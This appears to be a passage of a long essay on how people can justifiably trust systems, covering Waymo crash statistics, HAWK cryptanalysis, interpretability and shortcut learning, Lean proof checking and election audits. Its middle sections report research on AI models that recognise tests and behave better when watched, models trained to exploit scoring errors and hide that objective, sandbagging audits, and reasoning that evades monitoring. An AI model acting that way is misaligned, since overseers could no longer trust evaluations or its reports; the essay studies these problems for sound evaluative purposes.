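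Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with no significant snow. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the areas where it drives, which makes the comparison fairer for those streets but provides little evidence about driving on a freeway in a blizzard.

### Changes after the test

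All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions of its software, because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. The total is therefore good evidence about how its cars have done on average, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo relies on separate safety reviews to approve each new version.

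A company can have an excellent overall record and still fail repeatedly at one task that parents care about a great deal. Officials documented Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software. It said it had fully installed a correction by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the American road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date the company gave. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not appear in its crash statistics.

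An assessor can sometimes carry evidence over from an old version of a system to a new one. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to do this, if the assessor can justify some belief about how the two versions' failure rates are related. The justification might be, for instance, that an update to a car did not change the simple, separate safety system that brings it to a stop. Without such a reason, the assessor has to start collecting evidence again.

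### Tests that differ from real use

A record is also misleading if the test conditions are easier than real ones. Suppose a car's vision software fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian in heavy rain, but only one in a million otherwise. If 1% of real encounters happen in heavy rain, the software will fail in about 11 of every million encounters. Engineers who tested it only in dry weather would find one failure in a million, and more tests in dry weather would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

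Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. Engineers can try to choose test cases in the proportions that occur in real use. This works when they know those proportions, but for a new product they often don't, and people may use it differently once they have it.

A system may also go a long time without failing because conditions have been easy. Salako and Muhammad examine what happens if an assessor has some doubt that each success is independent of the last. A longer record without failures at first increases the assessor's worst-case confidence, but beyond a certain point further successes reduce it, because such a long run begins to suggest that the driving conditions have been easy. The assessor would then learn more by testing in varied conditions than by adding miles.

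Some systems can detect whether they are being tested or are in real use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and control pollution properly only during those tests. The good results accurately measured how the cars behaved in a laboratory. In this case engineers had deliberately written the behaviour into the software, and a person who read the code could have found it.

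AI models may do something similar without anyone intending it. Evaluators have found that some recent models can often recognise a test, and that some behave better when they do. This behaviour undermines the statistics more seriously than rain does. If a flawed model would behave well in every test it recognised, it would pass a million of them as easily as ten, so passing is hardly any evidence that the model is sound. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, monitor the model in real use, or inspect its internals for signs that it has recognised a test.

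### What two years of review missed

Outside experts can look for flaws that ordinary testing would never reveal. Cryptography depends heavily on this. Nobody can show that a code is secure by using it a million times, because even an insecure code works well until somebody finds a way to break it. Designers therefore publish their schemes for other cryptographers to attack, and a scheme that survives years of these attacks has no known flaw.

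HAWK was one of these schemes. It produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

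As with the pump inspections, how much it meant that the reviewers found no flaw depended on how likely they were to find one. Suppose one in five such schemes has a serious flaw. If two years of review would find half of these flaws, a scheme that survives it has about an 11% chance of being flawed, down from 20%. If the review would find 90% of them, the chance falls to about 2%. Nobody knows the true figures, and cases like HAWK suggest that people may have overestimated how much human review would find.

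A claim of "no known flaw" should therefore state who looked and when. A scheme that experts examined in 2024 without strong AI models has passed an easier test than one that has also survived attacks by such models. Attackers can use the same models, and $100,000 is not much for a government or a large criminal group. But HAWK is also a success for outside scrutiny. Its designers had published the details, and the weakness came to light before anyone had deployed the scheme. If they had kept it secret, customers might have bought it with the flaw still in it.

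### The suspicious seeds

Many systems use mathematical objects called elliptic curves to protect messages and signatures. The curves in widely used American standards came from starting numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had searched for seeds that produced curves with a weakness only it knew about. Nobody found such a weakness, but that did little to reassure them, since a well-hidden weakness would be one that outsiders could not find.

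The suspicion was an undercutting defeater, because it gave people a reason to doubt whether years of failed attacks were good evidence that the curves were strong. Evidence about where the seeds came from could remove the suspicion, but more failed attacks of the same kind could hardly do so.

For years, people looked for that evidence in the wrong place, because an NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that an internal model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

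The discovery makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but it does not show that the curves have no other weaknesses. The curves' strength has not changed since 2000, but users could have had better grounds for relying on them from the start if the NSA had explained how it chose the seeds in a way that others could check.

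## What does looking inside reveal that testing misses?

Testers see only what a system does in the cases somebody has tried, and they must count a right answer as right however the system reached it. Someone who understands the internals may be able to work out what the system would do in other cases, or notice that it has been getting right answers for a bad reason. They may also find behaviour that never appears in a test, as a reader of Volkswagen's code could have done. When lives are at stake, this is a strong argument for looking inside a system before relying on it. The best-known example is a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia.

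### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal weights until their outputs fit past cases. On one dataset, a neural network had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight.

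The researchers also tried a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the researchers asked the doctors about this, the doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tended to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

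Accuracy scores could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same records as the patients the network had learned from. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and most had survived, so rating them as low-risk made the network more accurate. A model that rated them by the high risk they would have faced at home would have scored worse.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule because a simpler model had, but nobody found the rule inside the network itself. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers decided to use logistic regression on real patients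 instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each patient a score by adding up separate contributions:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The model also has ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so a patient with the average risk of about 10% has a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's risk to about 23% or more. Doctors can see on a graph how each term changes the score. At least in this case, being readable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data, and Caruana says that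 it was as accurate as the best of the old networks.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that the model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed either problem in the 1990s.

### Was the model at fault, or the use of it?

London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, since patients with asthma did die less often with that care. The mistake would have been to treat this as a prediction of who would die without it. The problem extended beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome depended partly on treatments that the data left out. With full records of treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London therefore advises using a model only for decisions on which people have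 tested it. He also warns that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes.

Caruana agrees that whether a model is correct depends on its use. An insurance company that wants to know how many patients will die should prefer a model that includes the asthma pattern. But he thinks this makes it more important to see what a model has learned, because otherwise nobody can judge what uses it is suited for.

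London seems right about where the error lay, but his advice might not have helped anyone find it. The researchers knew what they wanted the model for, and the doctors knew that patients with asthma received special care. Nobody put these facts together until they read the rule. A trial in which the network decided whom to admit could also have exposed the error, but perhaps only after some patients had died.

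On the other hand, anyone who already suspected the asthma problem could have confirmed it without looking inside the network. They could have given it the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. The readable model was valuable mainly because people reading it could notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

### Shortcuts

Many models learn to rely on a cue that goes with the right answer in their training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this shortcut learning, and argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of it.

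Some of the early evidence came from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the new images from the original two systems.

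A network can easily learn to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. One that the researchers trained for this task was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common in two hospital systems or much more common in one. Networks trained on the unequal sets did better on new images from those two systems, but not on images from Indiana. This suggests that they had partly learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

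DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in the same way as several recently published ones. About half of the networks' predictive performance disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps often highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. These markers had a different style in the images of infected patients because those images came from a different source.

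To check whether the networks were using the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between images. The predictions changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the networks were using the markers. The test at other hospitals had shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped to show what it was.

Some shortcuts would not show up in an outside test. Suppose more men than women have the disease in both sets of data. A network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, as these could, would then seem to detect the disease in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a condition of using such systems on patients. Their evidence supports looking for shortcuts, but they confirmed the shortcut by changing the input and watching the output, which requires only black-box access. As in the pneumonia case, looking inside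 mostly helped them decide what to test.

Newer and much more capable models still use shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 80.89% of a set of image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, and still got 67.56% right when the researchers removed the images. It could evidently answer most of the questions from the text alone, though it may still have used the images when it had them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) gives the same caution about medical image questions, and proposes editing only the suspected cue in a question, leaving the medical content and the correct answer the same, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

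### Equal scores, different behaviour

When a model learns a shortcut, its training data have rewarded the wrong cue. Sometimes the data favour no single cue, so models trained on them can score equally well while working in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

Researchers trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test they were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network one standard deviation above that average would recognise about 22% of the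 photographs, and one the same distance below it about 17%. The standard scores gave little indication of which networks would do better on the pixelated photographs.

The same thing happened with ten networks for detecting eye disease, which again differed only in the random numbers used in training. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. A hospital that bought one of them because of its test score would be relying partly on luck.

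*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that this random variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

Underspecification shows that a good score on a standard test is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that people need to look inside. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between the networks with harder tests, and they recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour a system needs. This works if people know what conditions the system will face. If they don't, seeing which cues each network relied on might let someone choose between them.

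### Searching for planted flaws

In the X-ray studies, researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. To test whether people can find a flaw they don't already know about, researchers have planted flaws in AI models and asked others to find them.

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the process that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three out of four found it. Such a search can therefore succeed, but the number of successful teams does not show how much looking inside the model contributed. Researchers also cannot repeat the experiment with the same people once those people know the objective.

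Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of human teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these habits. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made up to ten guesses about the habit, and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

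With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. White-box tools were less useful. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points, partly because noisy results can distract the investigator from better ideas.

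One of the white-box tools was a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can more easily name. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. By chatting with the model, the investigator found the bias in only one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and found the bias in eight runs, but two black-box tools led to success in 15. Another model habitually cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which were a good clue, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

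The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a newer model might make better use of the same clues. Flaws that researchers plant by narrow training may also be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Human investigators have had trouble too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that a team with access to models' internals could not reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones.

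The results also depend on how researchers make the test models. Training a habit into a model can damage it, for example by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 19 small models with planted habits. The logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words, revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A white-box tool's poor result may therefore partly reflect damage to the test model.

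### Explanations that do not fit the system

Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning a separate method produces them after the system has given its result. They have to be simplified because a complete description of a large network would be impossible to follow, and they may leave out whatever produced the result.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises a good deal of evidence against these methods. One study proved that popular methods such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a result among the inputs, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Oh still defends post-hoc explanations in science, as approximations that suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. DeGrave and colleagues used their maps in this way. The defence does not help a doctor who has to act on an explanation before there is any chance to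 test it.

It is hard to say how good an explanation is, because people usually have no correct explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria that do not require one. The first applies to a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Let z and z′ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the system's output, and let X(z) be the method's explanation of z. If d measures how far apart two cases are, and D how far apart two explanations are, the criterion is

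if d(z, z′) < ε, then D(X(z), X(z′)) < δ;

if d(z, z′) > ε′, then D(X(z), X(z′)) > δ′.

The limits ε, δ, ε′ and δ′ depend on the context. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the second condition, because two different cases may occasionally deserve the same explanation.

The other criterion compares methods. If methods X and Y have the same goal, they should give nearly the same explanation of the same case, so D(X(z), Y(z)) should be small once the explanations are in a common form. Their explanations of quite different cases should not agree, since this would suggest that the methods agree for the wrong reasons.

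Popular methods for explaining a network's predictions often fail. In one study that Schuster and Boge cite, most saliency maps looked very similar whether the network had learned its task or had only random weights. In another, researchers shifted all the inputs by a constant amount, which left the predictions the same but changed several kinds of map. In other studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

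These criteria are more useful for rejecting explanations than for accepting them. Schuster and Boge admit that consistent explanations can still be wrong. For example, several methods might all highlight a patient's lungs even though the network relied mainly on something else. Where possible, an experiment on the system itself, such as swapping the markers, is better evidence. Models with planted flaws can also help, because the researchers know what a correct explanation should mention.

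### How much of a network can people read?

Some researchers try to read a network's internals directly instead of approximating them. The standard view has been that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, mixes several unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers built tools such as sparse autoencoders.

Recent work suggests that neurons are easier to read than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

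This is encouraging, but understanding a network's internals takes more than knowing what each neuron mainly does. Researchers would also need to know how the neurons affect one another, well enough to predict how changing some of them would change the network's behaviour. A flaw could lie in the neurons that remain hard to read, or in a combination of neurons that each look harmless.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable ones increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

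### Can inspection show that a flaw is absent?

One worn wheel shows that a clock has a flaw, but to show that it has none, someone would have to examine every part and know how the parts work together. This is sometimes possible for a small system. The readable pneumonia model has only 56 terms, so doctors can check them all. If they correct the asthma term, and no other term involves asthma, they know that a history of asthma will not directly lower any patient's score. Tests could not establish this so easily, because nobody can test every possible patient.

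Even then, the model may underestimate the risk to these patients. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data would not solve the problem, presumably because other facts, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. After removing a particular rule, the doctors would still need to know more about the patients to rule out its effect.

Nobody can yet read a large network completely, so people have to search it for flaws. As with the reviews of HAWK, finding nothing is stronger evidence of soundness if the search would probably have found any flaw that was there. Suppose one in five models has a hidden habit, and the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds 47% of hidden habits, as the white-box tools did on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, a model that passes still has about a 12% chance of having one. If it finds only 22%, the average for all tools on the hardest models,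 the chance is about 16%. Further searches would lower that chance if they tended to find what the first one missed. But these detection rates come from tests on flaws researchers had planted, and they may be much lower for a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

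## Can checking be arranged so that nobody has to understand the system?

People do not have to search a system for hidden flaws if they can check each of its results. Suppose someone says that 1,000,009 equals 293 × 3,413. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. The source doesn't have to be reliable. A program that got nine out of ten such questions wrong could still be useful, because its users could throw the wrong answers away.

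This kind of checking therefore does not require a good record, which computational reliabilism depends on. Mathematicians now check some very long proofs this way, and election officials can do something similar with voting machine results.

### How a small program can check a long proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for its readers to fill in. Each step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, such as the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q". Checking whether a step obeys such a rule takes no insight, so a program can do it.

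In Lean, the most popular system for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking. The author, human or AI, may find the proof in any way, but Lean accepts the theorem only if the kernel accepts every step. If the author makes a mistake or tries to cheat, some step will not follow, and the kernel should reject it.

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check them, which took more than 1,000 hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof, that is, go through all of it and see that it was right. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired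 a genius named Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought trusting a computer was rather similar. There might be good reasons to trust it, but they would be evidence about the computer, much as Hardwig's lorry driver has evidence about the engineer and not about the bridge.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal version of the proof of the four-color theorem, written in a system called Coq. It was no easier for a person to follow, but instead of trusting programs that Appel and Haken had written for this one problem, people could rely on a small, general checker that many others had used and examined.

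### What people still have to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives as an example the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

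An expert would spot this quickly in a two-line statement, but other statements are much harder to check. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult definitions.

Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Someone who heard that the proof was "checked in Lean" could easily think that the computer had checked all of it.

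The axioms matter too, because anyone who adds a false one can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and most mathematics in it needs only three standard ones, which few mathematicians worry about. Under one of them, for example, two statements are equal if each implies the other.

The checker itself may also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that somebody else had written in a different programming language. But the proof was invalid, because it exploited a bug in each checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped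 a check on one unusual kind of definition, while the week-old copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. This seems too pessimistic. De Moura reports that an AI specialised in cybersecurity later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Still, two checkers protect less well against cheating than against accidents. They are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but someone who knows the weaknesses of both can write an invalid proof that both accept.

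Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision. Lean's ordinary kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into a form a computer can run, could also cause errors, so the developers translated con-leche into a second language with a different compiler. People must always trust something, as O'Neill said of auditors, but they now have much less to trust than if they had to accept a long proof by an unknown author.

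### A proof that nobody had read

OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. The day after the release, Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean version but that apparently no human had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper's main construction "alien craziness" and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

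A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and through them how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary language would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

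Nobody had read Alpöge's proof through, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in it. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

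In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check it and con-leche took just over three minutes, both on powerful computers. Sutherland also posted the files, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check without taking his word or Alpöge's.

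On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a very different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the president as saying that another mathematician had studied it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about 90 people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof had a central gap because the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof Alpöge announced was correct, although nobody had read it.

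This is only one pair of proofs, but other results suggest the same conclusion. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

### Why mathematicians still wanted to understand

Some philosophers think such proofs lack something essential. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can check the proof alone. Tymoczko would probably have agreed.

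This is a weak reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. Few mathematicians check long proofs outside their own field, and Masullo's proof shows how much a careful reader can miss. It is a better argument about what proofs are for. Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?", and that Alpöge's proof "doesn't answer it at all". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding. The proxy worked as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it.

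A simpler result from July 2026 shows the difference between checking and understanding. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that if a map made of polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Anthropic's Fable model helped to find a counterexample, which turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

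2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the map can be undone near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from the output alone which of the three it came from. Readers can confirm this using only fractions; for the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example in another proof system, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

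The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. He did not doubt that it worked, but thought it looked like a "massive miracle". For the map to have the right property, 1,329 coefficients all had to be zero, and a typical polynomial of degree seven, the highest degree in the map, has only 120 adjustable coefficients.

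Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, A, B and C, so it can arise in three ways, as A × BC, B × AC or C × AB, and three inputs can therefore give the same output. But if the cubic changes only slightly, one can still tell which factor was multiplied by the product of the other two, so the multiplication can be undone locally. Tao could verify one step by calculation, but it still seemed miraculous to him, and he had no fully satisfying explanation of it. Even so, a mathematician who follows this argument has a better idea of where to look for similar examples than one who has only the formulas.

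McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao said the most valuable part of the whole process is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, others had shortened the Riemann proof to about 300,000 lines and written several guides to it. The company Axiom had also extended the proof's method to related hypotheses, although that result still depended on three published theorems.

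People who only want to use the theorem don't need any of this. For example, a well-known test for whether a number is prime is guaranteed to be fast and accurate only if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test requires, so programmers can now rely on the guarantee without knowing why it holds.

### Checking an election without trusting the machines

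Because ballots are secret, voters cannot check a result the way a bank's customer checks a statement against receipts, so a fault in a voting machine's software might go unnoticed. In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may still fail or be attacked, but there must be other evidence that would reveal a wrong result.

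A machine that stores votes only in its own memory cannot meet this requirement, because the software being checked produces all the evidence. A scanner that counts paper ballots can meet it, but only if people look at the paper, and counting every ballot by hand is slow.

A risk-limiting audit usually requires much less work. Officials examine randomly chosen ballots until these support the reported winner strongly enough, and if they never do, the officials count everything by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner. One method, BRAVO, was published by Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates in 2012. With two candidates, a reported result of 55% to 45% and a risk limit of 5%, it works like this:

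1. Officials list how many ballots each box contains, and roll dice in public to start the random selection.
2. They set a score to 1.
3. They draw a ballot at random, read it by eye and put it back. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. If it is for the loser, they multiply it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.
4. If the score has reached 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they confirm the winner. Otherwise they draw again, or give up and count every ballot.

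To see why this works, suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to raise the score by 10% or lower it by 10%, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse for the gambler and the chance is smaller. It is below one in 8,000 if the true result was 45% to 55%, the reverse of the reported one.

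If the report is accurate, the average number of ballots needed is about

(ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)) / (s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))),

where α is the risk limit and s the winner's share. Here this is 3.043/0.00501, or about 608 ballots. The number of votes cast does not appear in the formula, so a city and a large country with the same percentages would need the same sample. The margin matters much more. A 60–40 result needs about 150 ballots on average, but a 51–49 result needs about 15,000, and in a small town it would be easier to count them all.

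The chance that a confirmed winner really lost is not the same as the 5%, because it also depends on how likely a wrong result was before the audit, as with the reactor tests. If wrong results are rare, the chance is far below 5%.

The audit assumes that the paper ballots are correct. If someone has replaced ballots or a box has gone missing, the audit may confirm the wrong winner even if the statistics are correct. Officials therefore have to guard the ballots and track how many there are without relying on the machines. The ballots must also show what the voters wanted, which is less certain if a machine prints them. In a study published in 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues held a mock election in public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Only 40% of the voters looked at their printouts, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something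 was wrong. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem.

### Must every citizen be able to follow the check?

About two million Germans voted in the 2005 federal election on electronic machines that kept no paper record. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional because elections must be public, which means that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count reliably and without special expertise. The court held that official tests of sample machines could not make up for the loss of this check. It let the election result stand because there was no evidence that the machines had made mistakes. The ruling still allows electronic voting if, for example, voters can see a separate paper record of their votes.

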